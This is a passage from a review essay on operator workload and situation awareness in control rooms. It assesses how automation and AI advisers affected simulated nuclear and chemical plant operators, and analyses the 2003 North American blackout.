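Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and it tends to fall as load rises. It also changes with stress, speech, posture and physical fitness, which are hard to keep constant in a control room. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Under load, theta waves at the front of the brain and the faster beta waves usually strengthen, while alpha waves weaken. Movement disturbs the signal, and different waves can give conflicting results. In one of the experiments by Watkins and colleagues, monitoring a gauge appeared less demanding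 than the other tasks when judged by theta and beta waves, but more demanding when judged by alpha waves.

Researchers often recommend using several measures of cognitive load together. This helps when the measures agree, but there is no general rule for deciding which to believe when they don't.

### Nuclear procedures with more and less automation

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of emergency procedure in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*. Their participants were 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects, none of whom had operated a plant. Each student handled a simulated steam generator tube rupture three times, once each with paper, electronic and computer-based procedures. The electronic procedures put the same pages as the paper ones on a screen, with links between them. The computer-based procedures also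 displayed the readings and controls needed for the current step, which integrated some of the data but left the actions to the student.

Workload fell with each increase in automation, and performance improved. On the team's scale, students scored 21.9 points higher with the computer-based procedures than with paper. But when the experimenters froze each run once to ask questions about the plant, students did worst with the computer-based procedures, and their share of correct answers was about 17 percentage points lower than with paper. They had noticed less about the plant's current state and were worse at predicting what would happen next, although their understanding of what the readings meant did not differ significantly.

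When the team tested the six NASA-TLX scales separately, only physical demand differed significantly. The students may have saved more effort on handling paper and looking for controls than on thinking. But with only 20 students, the test could have missed a real fall in mental demand.

Watkins and colleagues went further and automated the steps themselves. In the first of their two experiments, 45 university students with no nuclear experience played a reactor operator during a simulated loss of AC power. Each student was to complete the same 25 steps under two arrangements. Under management by consent, the software proposed a result and the student had to approve or override it. Under management by exception, the software went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time. These arrangements correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The software was correct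 about 90% of the time, and the students knew it was not perfect.

The higher level did not reduce workload, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The average NASA-TLX score was 22 under management by consent and 25 under management by exception, and the difference was not significant. Time pressure rose significantly, from 19 to 28, and students also gave higher workload ratings during the task. They responded faster, in 7.3 seconds on average instead of 8.8, but the time limit may have hurried them, so faster responses don't necessarily mean the task was easier. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the override window was itself a demand.

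The heart measurements are hard to use as support for either view. Heart rate variability was lower under management by exception, which is consistent with a higher load. But it was well above its resting level under both arrangements, and load should have lowered it. Movement and speech may have affected the readings.

*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, a 2025 article in the journal *Safety*, reports on the same experiment. According to the article, students also responded to the gauges significantly faster under management by exception, in 10.1 seconds instead of 12.5, but Watkins and colleagues report that this difference was not significant. If the article is right, the students had more attention to spare even though they felt more hurried.

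The article also compares the consent arrangement with an earlier study of students who had no automation. The average workload score was 31 without automation and 22 with it. Time pressure, effort and frustration were all lower with automation, but mental demand was almost the same, at 39 and 38. The earlier students also worked in crews of three and met the steps in a different order. They rated the demands of spoken language far higher, at 70 compared with 10. Much of the difference in workload may therefore have come from talking to the crew.

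In their second experiment, Watkins and colleagues tested 31 students under management by consent. In one run, the software put a box around the exact instrument the student needed, and in the other it boxed a larger area. The larger box raised mental demand from 24 to 31, but overall workload stayed very low, at about 17 out of 100. Even with such a low workload, the students caught only 58% of the changes on the secondary gauges.

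Watkins and colleagues see underload as a possible concern, and some of the brain measurements fit that view. Students who did well on the main tasks also tended to do well on the gauges, so they apparently weren't neglecting one for the other. Still, the experiment can't show that low load caused the misses. Students earning course credit have less reason to care about a gauge than operators whose plant might be damaged, and the experiment had no busier condition in which people caught more.

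### Evidence from people who do the work

Afzal and colleagues studied only three operators, all in Brisbane, at the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs one of the world's longest connected electricity networks. One operator had under a year of experience, another had 15 years and the third had nearly 30. Each had seven screens. The team measured them over two days of training exercises and two days of real operation, using heart recordings, eye-tracking glasses and a questionnaire that rates eight kinds of demand from 0 to 100.

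The bushfire exercise produced some of the highest loads. The operator with 15 years' experience rated the workload at 31 at the start, 80 when the first fire reports came in and 100 when a power line failed. The rating stayed at 100 throughout the second half, and the operator wrote that there was too much to do to finish every task. The written procedure was on one screen, and the operator kept looking back at it from the other screens. Procedures were Word documents, which operators had to find by hand among hundreds of files.

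This was extraneous load, and removing much of it does not require advanced AI. Afzal and colleagues recommend linking alarms and procedures to the relevant displays and putting related applications closer together. They did not test these changes, and the study included no AI adviser.

It also shows how much ratings depend on the person and the situation. The trainee rated a routine opening phase in one exercise at 7, but two uneventful afternoons of normal operation in the real control room at 80. In an exercise with a cyberattack, the trainee's rating dropped from 71 to 15 after the operators discovered the attack, while the rating of the experienced colleague, who was handling the response, rose from 59 to 81. Measuring only the trainee would have suggested that the discovery made the work easier.

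In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) tested three experienced press-line operators from the car industry at a simulated control panel. They used two versions of an AI adviser to make maintenance decisions about four abnormal situations. One version displayed only warnings and error codes, and the other added causes, confidence indicators and recommended actions. Apak reports that the operators worked harder to understand the bare warnings and had better situation awareness with the explanations.

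That is plausible, since an operator given an error code still has to find the cause. But Apak publishes no workload scores, response times or accuracy figures, and the operators saw the same situations with both versions, so practice may have helped. Apak also concludes that as automation increases, workload falls and the ability to respond to unusual situations declines. The experiment can't support that conclusion because it compared two ways of presenting advice and did not vary the level of automation.

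*A Human-Centered AI Task Management System for Cognitive Load Reduction* (Rahman, Billah and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a prototype that creates and prioritises tasks, estimates budgets and interprets technical drawings. The ten participants, mostly plant supervisors, rated mental demand at 1.8 and time pressure at 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. They completed 93% of the tasks, with an error rate of 6%.

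These scores show that people found the prototype easy to use in short tests, where tasks took 2.4 minutes on average. The tests could not establish whether it reduced load, because nobody did the same tasks without it. Participants said it took less mental effort than their previous tools, but they were comparing it with different work from memory. The result is also weak evidence about control rooms, because a supervisor planning a maintenance job faces different demands from a board operator dealing with falling tank pressure.

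### Whether support removes load or moves it

A common worry is that AI support replaces some work with other work. The operator spends less time looking for the cause of a fault, but has to read the advice, check it and deal with false warnings. The company may then give the operator more equipment to look after.

Reading advice takes some attention, but there is little evidence that it takes a lot. Afzal and colleagues cite research in which operators spent longer on alarms that came with a lot of information than on those with little. In the first experiment by Watkins and colleagues, students reported more of one kind of reading demand under management by exception. But this was the only significant difference among 14 scales, and one such result could easily arise by chance.

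Checking the AI's output may add much more load. An operator who verifies a diagnosis by going through every reading saves very little effort, while one who accepts it immediately saves a lot but would not notice if it were wrong. A low workload score is therefore ambiguous unless we also know how much the operator checked. The rise in time pressure under management by exception is consistent with the idea that checking replaces some of the load the AI removes. However, the studies did not measure checking, so we can't say how much of the saving it offset.

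People can also respond to extra load by checking less. In the second experiment by Watkins and colleagues, some steps required students to watch a gauge for five minutes. When the software boxed only the general area of the gauge, students completed 52% of these steps by accepting the software's correct answer, up from 41%. They may have dealt with the extra searching by leaving more of the monitoring to the software. The increase appeared in only one of the four task types, so the result needs to be replicated.

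Whether an early-warning model saves an operator time depends on how many of its warnings are false. Suppose it raises 12 warnings in a shift, three of them real. Checking all 12 at five minutes each takes an hour. If each real warning saves 15 minutes of diagnosis, the operator saves 45 minutes and loses 15 minutes overall. The model might still be worth having if it prevented a fire, but the company could not justify it as a way of saving the operator's time.

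Shen and Xu (2026), in *Intelligent chemical production mode occupational health risk identification, assessment and intervention study*, found that the frequency of information overload was one of the three most influential factors in their model of health risks at a highly automated petrochemical site. They also describe how false alarms repeatedly put workers under stress. The study modeled many risks at once and did not compare operators' load with and without AI warnings, so it supports the concern that these warnings add to cognitive load but does not measure by how much.

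Management decides whether operators take on more equipment, and none of these studies followed a plant through such a change. Nuclear designers do expect automation to let operators supervise several small reactors. If a company fills every minute the software saves with more equipment, the average load may return to where it was, but the operator will have more plant to know about. If a storm upsets two units at once, both will need attention. The students missed four in ten gauge changes while reporting very low workload, so it isn't safe to assume that unused attention will automatically go to another unit, though trained operators might do better.

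There is also a good case that support frees useful attention. Qing and colleagues found lower workload and better performance together, and the faster responses to the gauges in the *Safety* article suggest that students had some attention left over. An analysis that pooled 18 experiments also found that workload tended to fall as automation increased, as long as the automation worked properly. An operator who no longer has to search hundreds of files for a procedure during a bushfire saves effort without having to trust a diagnosis.

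But the saved attention improves oversight only if the operator directs it to the plant. Qing and colleagues suggest that less physical work lets operators concentrate more on analysing the system, though their own results suggest the opposite. Students using the computer-based procedures had less searching to do, but they mostly watched the procedure screen and gave less attention to the other three screens. The searching had made them look at the rest of the plant, even though it was a burden.

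## Situation awareness: what operators know when software combines the data

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening in the plant, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The students who stopped looking at the other three screens lost some of it. Software that combines data can give operators much of this awareness so they don't have to piece it together from separate readings, but it can also leave them knowing only what it displays.

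### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, divided situation awareness into three levels in 1995, and most later research builds on this division. At the first level, perception, an operator at the methanol tank notices that the nitrogen flow has dropped to 2 cubic metres an hour. At the second, comprehension, the operator realises that this is too little to fill the space the methanol leaves. At the third, projection, the operator expects the pressure to become dangerous within minutes unless somebody raises the flow or slows the pump.

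An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for example by reading every gauge correctly but misunderstanding the fault. Researchers judge awareness against the real state of the plant, so an operator who reasons correctly from the reading of a pressure sensor that has drifted can still be wrong.

Situation awareness is different from general plant knowledge. The engineer who designed the tank knows why it would implode, but doesn't know what its pressure is tonight. Situation awareness is also related to workload, but low workload doesn't guarantee it. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, tested people who operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But a bored operator with almost nothing to do may also know very little about the plant's current state. Confidence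 is a poor guide to awareness too, because an operator whose display has frozen on normal values has good reason to feel sure.

### How researchers measure it

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own experience after a task. Salmon and colleagues credit it to Taylor (1990) in their review *Situation awareness measurement*. The usual form has ten items, each with a rating from 1 to 7. Three items cover the demand on attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four cover the supply of attention: alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. The last three cover understanding: the quantity of information, its quality and the operator's familiarity with the situation. The score is:

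SA = U − (D − S)

U, D and S are the totals for understanding, demand and supply, and the score can range from −14 to 46. Because the formula subtracts demand, an operator who understands a chaotic situation scores lower than one who understands a quiet situation equally well.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests what operators know. Researchers freeze the simulator at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens and ask questions such as "Is the nitrogen flow above or below normal?" or "Which alarm will go off next?" They compare the answers with the true state of the simulated plant.

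In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulator keeps running and the screens stay on while researchers ask the operator one question at a time. The operator may postpone each question until a convenient moment. The researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it takes. The reasoning is that operators don't need to memorise every value if they know where to find it quickly.

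These measures can give very different results for the same person. Suppose the pressure sensor on the methanol tank has drifted and the nitrogen flow has fallen, but the operator has been watching the software's display, which still shows the tank in green as "normal".

| Measure | Result | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| SART | U = 18, D = 6, S = 20, so SA = 18 − (6 − 20) = 32 | The operator feels well informed and unhurried |
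| SAGAT | 2 of 6 answers correct | The operator remembers little about the tank |
| SPAM | 5 of 6 answers correct, in 12 seconds on average | The operator can find the readings when somebody asks |

The SPAM result is encouraging only if something would prompt the operator to look. In the experiment, the researcher's question prompted operators to look, and it may have created some of the awareness it was supposed to measure. Nobody would ask that question in a real control room. A team that used only SART or only SPAM could report that the green symbol worked well, while a team that used only SAGAT would report the opposite. This disagreement between measures is a reason for caution about the formaldehyde-plant adviser, whose users scored lower on one measure of awareness.

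*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, favours SAGAT. SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, while SPAM did so in 64% of its studies. SART scores mostly did not correlate with scores from either, and seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness.

But all the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. The percentages also depend on the researchers' expectations being right. If a new display made no difference to awareness, a measure that found no difference would be correct but would count as a failure. SAGAT is also impractical in a working refinery, because nobody can pause the plant to ask its operators questions.

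### The charge of circularity

Critics such as the safety researcher Sidney Dekker object to using situation awareness to explain accidents. An investigator might say that an operator missed a rising level because of lost situation awareness, when the only evidence of that loss is that the operator missed the level. This explains nothing, and it can make blaming the operator sound scientific.

I think the objection succeeds against many accident reports.

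This criticism is much weaker against experiments, where researchers can measure awareness before anything goes wrong and then see whether people with low scores make more mistakes. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues more broadly that the published criticisms rest on misreadings of the three-level model.

*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) replies to Dekker differently. It concedes that his criticism of the concept would be fair if situation awareness were something that breaks inside one person's head. It instead proposes distributed situation awareness, in which knowledge is spread across people and equipment, and awareness is lost by the system as a whole. An investigator would then ask who or what held the missing information and why it did not reach the person who needed it.

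In a 2021 meta-analysis, Bakdash and colleagues pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The concept of awareness is not circular when researchers measure it separately from performance, because the correlation would be close to 1 if the two were the same thing. But awareness accounts for only about 7% of the variation in performance, and individual results could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. A display that improves awareness may therefore do little for performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, calls the association moderate. This may not differ much from the 2021 finding, since researchers conventionally call a correlation of 0.3 medium.

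### What a combined picture adds and hides

Power grid operators rely on software to combine data in ways they could not manage themselves. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the main tool, a state estimator. Instruments report voltages, power flows and switch positions from part of the network. The estimator fits these measurements to a mathematical model of the grid and calculates voltages and flows everywhere, including places without instruments. Contingency analysis then removes one line or generator at a time from the model and calculates whether anything else would overload.

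In Endsley's terms, the instruments support perception, the estimator supports comprehension and the contingency analysis supports projection. An operator with only the raw readings might see that every line was within its limits but not realise that losing one more line would overload another.

The same convenience gives operators less reason to look at the raw readings. Because the software now combines the readings from the two pressure gauges on the methanol tank, an operator may stop comparing them. This saves attention, but the operator loses the habit that would reveal a drifting sensor if the software mishandled it.

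Operators also cannot see what the software has filtered out, and an empty warning list may mean that the software has stopped. A display frozen on its last good values looks much like one showing a steady plant. Showing the time of the last update would help, but only if operators look at it.

An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of the process because a machine has been handling it. They check the plant less often, and they remember conclusions less easily because they receive them without working through the evidence. They also lose the feedback that comes from acting. Somebody who adjusts a valve by hand may notice that it has become sluggish, whereas a controller may compensate without anyone noticing. When the machine fails, the operator has to work out the state of the plant while the process keeps changing. Researchers dispute how far experienced operators lose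 track of the process in this way.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some for as long as four days. The Task Force traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. MISO, a regional coordinator, was supposed to monitor a wider area, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring grid.

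| Time | What happened | What people in the control rooms believed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 p.m. | MISO's state estimator produced a result with too much error | An analyst fixed the error and thought the tool was back to normal |
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled | The operators took the silence to mean that all was well |
| 2:27 p.m. | The Star–South Canton line tripped (disconnected automatically) and reconnected | AEP phoned at 2:32, but FirstEnergy had no alarm and did not pursue it |
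| 3:05 p.m. | The Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree and tripped | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO noticed |
| 3:32 p.m. | The Hanna–Juniper line touched a tree and tripped | FirstEnergy's operators suspected a problem on somebody else's system |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton tripped for the last time | A minute later, an operator told computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating |
| 4:06 p.m. | The Sammis–Star line tripped, and the failures spread out of control | FirstEnergy had still not declared an emergency |

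MISO's trouble began when its state estimator's model showed an out-of-service line as working. To investigate, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst corrected the model and had good results by 1:07 p.m., but forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch.

Colleagues discovered this at about 2:40, but the estimator failed again because its model did not reflect that another line had tripped at 2:02. An engineer suspected that line, but a MISO operator insisted, wrongly, that it was in service. The mismatch was useful evidence that the grid had changed, but for almost an hour the staff could not get the estimator to work. It returned to full automatic operation at 4:04, two minutes before the cascade.

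FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. Nothing was set up to warn the operators that the alarms had failed. The main server went down at 2:41, and the stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds now took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and investigators found no sign that any operator reported the flat lines.

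The computer staff received automatic pages about the servers but did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working.

Yet most of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to MISO and AEP. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the screens by hand, slowly and with difficulty. Instead, they dismissed what other people told them because there were no alarms. When AEP phoned again at 3:19 to confirm the earlier trip, FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. AEP then decided to treat its own equipment's record as a "fluke".

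Power plants called to report voltage spikes, and one FirstEnergy operator concluded that it had to be "somebody else's problem". At 3:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line hit a tree, but named the wrong line. The operator checked that line, saw power flowing through it and became more confused. Around the same time, the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. According to the Task Force, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout, but by 3:46 it may already have been too late.

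The blackout shows that operators can take a lack of alarms as evidence that all is well, and can keep believing it even when outsiders directly report problems. It also shows that operators can struggle when software combines too little of the data. MISO received signals that switches had opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but its operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they did not notice the Harding–Chamberlin failure until that evening.

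FirstEnergy's alarm software compared readings with fixed limits and reported changes in equipment. It did not learn from data, diagnose faults or recommend actions, so operators had no advice to trust or reject, and the blackout is not evidence about how they treat advice from AI. We also can't tell whether working alarms would have prevented the blackout, because FirstEnergy had other problems. It had let trees grow too close to its lines, had not studied how vulnerable the area was, and had not given its operators simulator training for emergencies. Its contingency analysis was probably running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it.

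*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, attributes the blackout to the decisions, actions and failures to act of people and organisations, and does not accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. The Task Force does list "inadequate situational awareness" as one of four groups of causes, but it avoids the circular explanation by specifying what was missing, such as backup monitoring tools and procedures for telling operators that their software had failed. The blackout fits the idea of distributed awareness well, because AEP knew about the first trip within minutes and FirstEnergy's computers held accurate readings, but the people who could have cut demand did not put this information together in time.

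### Experiments with high automation

In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) tested whether operators could maintain situation awareness while automation handled most of the work. The 16 participants in the study, held at Idaho National Laboratory, were laboratory employees, and only four had process control experience. They ran a simulated chemical plant that heated water, mixed it with a fictional chemical and supplied two customers. Seven levels, temperatures and concentrations had to stay within range.

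Each participant trained for a day and then worked through four sessions. Each session included 20 minutes at each of four levels of automation. In manual mode, the participant did everything. In intermediate mode, the software proposed corrections for the participant to confirm or ignore. In adaptable mode, the participant chose which parts of the plant to hand over. In automatic mode, the software ran the whole plant unless the participant stepped in. Customers changed their orders during the runs, and pumps developed faults that the software could not handle.

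| Mode | Seconds out of range in the minute after an order change | Seconds out of range in the minute after a pump fault | Score for recalling recent events, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.81 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.74 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.74 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 5.73 |

Automation helped considerably with order changes but hurt considerably with faults. Le Blanc and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that it also reduced awareness. Recall scores, collected by freezing the simulation, differed by only 0.08 points out of 6. When asked which of the seven values were currently out of range, participants scored lowest in manual mode, at 6.83 out of 7 compared with about 6.95 in the other modes. The researchers point out that this question was easier in the automated modes because usually nothing was out of range.

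Nearly everyone scored close to full marks, so the questions could hardly have detected a large difference in awareness. Neither tested whether participants could predict what would happen next. The slower response to faults is consistent with being out of the loop, but it has a simpler partial explanation. If a faulty pump was in automatic mode, participants had to spend time switching it to manual before they could correct the flow.

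The self-ratings differed from both. On the SART, participants rated adaptable mode as the most stable and least complex, and as leaving them the most spare mental capacity. But their performance after a fault was about twice as bad in adaptable mode as in manual mode. With practice, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth.

In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the best degree of automation for diagnosis and action. They started from a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps an operator takes from noticing a signal to acting on it and what the operator knows after each step. They defined levels of automation by which steps the software takes over, combined the levels into numbered schemes and compared the schemes in a simulated steam generator task.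 Schemes D7 (which they call consensual operation) and D8 (high automation) had the best combined results.

This supports a high degree of automation for that task, but a combined result can hide a trade-off like the one at Idaho, where the better mode depends on the mix of events. If one event in ten is a fault, the average time out of range is about 2.6 seconds in automatic mode and 7.8 in manual mode. If half the events are faults, the averages are about 8.9 and 6.9. The two modes perform equally when faults make up about 39% of events, which is far more than any plant would tolerate, so automatic mode would nearly always do better by this measure. But the measure gives a second out of range after a fault the same weight as a second after a routine order change, even though a fault at a real plant could start a fire.

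## Tests of an AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

The formaldehyde-plant adviser cannot run the plant by itself, unlike the software in the Idaho experiment. Researchers in Turin and Dublin had people handle faults with or without the adviser, so their experiment is the most direct test of how AI advice affects an operator's speed, workload and awareness. At least six papers report on it, but they all draw on the same 92-participant experiment, so agreement between them is not replication.

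### The plant and its three faults

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kilograms of 30% formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. It has six sections. Methanol leaves the tank, turns to gas in the methanol section and mixes with gas from the compressor. The heat-recovery section warms this mixture before it enters the reactor and cools the product afterwards, and the absorber dissolves the product in water. The plant has 80 alarms, including nuisance alarms irrelevant to the fault. The middle screen showed participants an overview of the plant, and the left-hand screen showed diagrams of individual sections. The right-hand screen held the alarm list, a graph of production and, for some groups, the procedures and the adviser's suggestion box.

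All participants faced the same three faults in the same order, for 15 to 18 minutes each. First the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, then the main nitrogen supply. The last fault, the only one with an alarm flood, was in heat recovery, where the temperature control failed and adjusting the cooling water by hand did not help. Participants had to call a supervisor, who sent a field operator, and then keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

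*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset that the papers share. The team divided the participants into four groups of 23, each with a little more support than the one before.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
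| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. A session took two hours, the first of which was training (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*).

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people who had no AI adviser with 25 who had one. These appear to be groups 3 and 4, because one of their tables uses those labels, although the numbers don't quite match.

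### Faster reactions to the tank faults

The researchers measured two times from the start of a fault. Reaction time ended when the participant switched the relevant control from automatic to manual. For the tank faults, response time ended when the participant set the nitrogen valve correctly or switched to the backup supply. The table gives averages in seconds for 21 people in each group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the adviser had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

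| Fault | Reaction without adviser | Reaction with adviser | p | Response without adviser | Response with adviser | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | Below 0.01 | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | Below 0.01 | 361 | 155 | Below 0.01 |
| Heat recovery | 190 | 117 | 0.14 | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

Participants with the adviser responded to the two tank faults about three minutes sooner than those without it, a large difference when a tank may implode within minutes. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report a significantly faster response to the pressure-control fault, but the p-value of 0.07 is above their own significance threshold.

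The shorter response time for the heat-recovery fault with the adviser, 680 seconds, may reflect worse performance. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs from the same experiment and treated response time for this fault as a survival time, which ends with the participant's last action before the temperature rises sharply. A perfect run lasts 1,080 seconds, so a longer time is better. If the earlier paper used the same definition, people with the adviser kept control for almost two minutes less on average, although this difference was not significant either.

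It is also unclear how much of the time saved on the tank faults came from the advice. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that the suggestion box displayed the cause of the fault before the alarm went off. People without the adviser had to spot the falling pressure themselves or wait for the alarm. Their reaction times to the pressure-control fault had a standard deviation of 46 seconds, compared with 131 seconds in the adviser group, as we would expect if most people without the adviser were waiting for the alarm. An ordinary alarm with an earlier trigger might have saved much of the time without any diagnosis or recommendation.

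Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report better overall performance with the adviser, but for the tank faults they rated performance only by recovery time. The fastest quarter of participants were rated optimal, the next quarter good and the slower half poor. Half of the participants had to be rated poor however well they did, so the ratings give no information beyond the recovery times.

### Less frustration, but no clear fall in workload

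Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in overall NASA-TLX score (p = 0.59 in one test and 0.21 in another), mental demand, time pressure or effort. These results don't support the conclusion in their abstract that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload.

Only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.02. The team tested six scales, so even if the adviser had no effect on any of them, there would be roughly a one in four chance of at least one significant result. The result is still plausible, because searching for the right procedure while the pressure falls is frustrating. But a less frustrated operator does not necessarily have more attention for the rest of the plant.

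The paper also cites a lower heart rate as evidence of reduced workload, based on 14 people without the adviser and 17 with it (p-values of 0.05 and 0.09). The researchers compared raw heart rates without allowing for differences between individuals, so the adviser group may have included more people with a naturally slow pulse. Skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with arousal, did not differ significantly between the groups. When Abbas and colleagues reanalysed what appear to be the same two groups, both skin measures were somewhat higher with the adviser. The body measurements therefore don't consistently indicate lower stress.

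### Different questions about awareness

The two measures of situation awareness gave different results. Participants with and without the adviser did not differ significantly on any of the ten items of SART, in which participants rate themselves. But those with the adviser scored significantly lower overall on SPAM, which asks questions during the task. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied too much on the adviser and understood the situation less well.

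This is hard to accept as it stands because of how the team used SPAM. The researchers listened to each answer and scored it from 1 (very low awareness) to 5 (high awareness), rather than marking it right or wrong. They also asked the two groups different questions. Amazu and colleagues list these questions in the paper on all four groups, and the table paraphrases the ones for the tank faults.

| Meant to test | Question without the adviser | Question with the adviser | Score with the adviser |
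|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of these two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI support about? | Lower, p below 0.01 |
| Understanding | Why did the low-pressure alarm go off, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? | No significant difference |
| Projection | What will change in the system now that you have done this, and why? | The same | Lower, p below 0.01 |

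We can learn very little from the lower perception score, because one group answered a question about the plant and the other a question about the software. The questions also came at different times, around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes for most participants but right after particular actions for those with the adviser.

The projection question is better evidence because both groups were asked it in the same words. People with the adviser were worse at explaining what their own action would do to the plant. We would expect this from someone who set the nitrogen flow to 5.6 because the screen recommended it. I think this is the best reason in the experiment to worry about awareness, but it is only one question, and the scorers could tell which group each participant was in.

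Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that situation awareness increased, but their results show lower SART and SPAM scores in the adviser group. Within that group, participants who more often acknowledged the adviser's suggestions had higher SPAM scores. But two of the group's three SPAM questions were about the suggestions, so participants who paid attention to the suggestion box would answer them better whether or not they knew more about the plant.

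### Coloured alarms and the limits of the adviser

In the first paper on all four groups, Amazu and colleagues mostly report how participants rated their support, on a scale from 1 to 5. Group 1 rated its help with alarm priorities 2.81 during the pressure-control fault, while the other groups rated theirs between 4.27 and 4.43. This difference is to be expected, because group 1's alarms were all white and it had no such help. Groups 3 and 4 did not differ significantly in how they rated the procedures, and all four groups rated them lower during the heat-recovery fault.

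The 2025 analysis is more informative because it draws on participants' actions. Amazu and colleagues included 87 of the 92 participants and compared each group with the next.

| Change in support | Tank faults | Heat-recovery fault |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured alarms instead of white | Fewer alarms during the pressure-control fault | Fewer failures (p = 0.034) and longer survival times (p = 0.002) |
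| Procedures on screen instead of paper | Faster response to the pressure-control fault (p = 0.029) | No significant difference in outcomes |
| AI adviser added | Faster reaction and recovery, and fewer alarms | No significant difference in outcomes |

The adviser did not significantly change participants' failure rate for any of the three faults. For the tank faults, the rates with and without it were practically identical. After the nitrogen supply failed, the consequences were less severe with the adviser (p = 0.004), on a scale that runs from a safe plant through air in the tank to shutdown and implosion. Air can form a flammable mixture with methanol vapour, so keeping it out matters even if the tank does not implode.

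During the alarm flood, colouring the alarms, which requires no AI, apparently helped more than adding the adviser. The comparison slightly favours the colours, because the adviser group already had them and so had less to gain. Some of the evidence for the colours is also weak. The team ran 31 tests on their effect, so a p-value of 0.034 could easily be chance, though the longer survival times are more convincing. Group 2 also set the reactor's cooling less accurately than group 1, which is odd if it had better control. Missing data may have distorted these accuracy scores, because the team replaced six missing values with zero, which on this measure means no error.

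The null result also does not show that the adviser was useless in a flood. With groups this small, the difference would not have been significant even if half as many people had failed with the adviser (5 of 21) as without it (10 of 21).

There are good reasons, however, to expect the adviser to help less here. Its recommended cooling temperature for the reactor kept swinging up and down, so participants who followed it had to make constant, abrupt changes while dealing with other alarms. Abbas and colleagues found that the adviser group's accuracy fell and its workload ratings rose in the alarm flood. Amazu and colleagues report that no participants followed the supervisor's instruction to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and advice that changes every few moments is hard to follow when attention is divided.

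### How participants used the adviser

Many people in group 4 followed the ordinary procedures even though the adviser was on the screen, and some turned to it only when they saw they had no time for the full procedure. Several did not notice its suggestion at first. Others tried to follow the advice and the procedure together, thought that the two conflicted, and gave up on the adviser. Amazu and colleagues attributed this to redundant information. The adviser's list of steps was shorter than the procedure's, so the two did not match even when they led to the same remedy.

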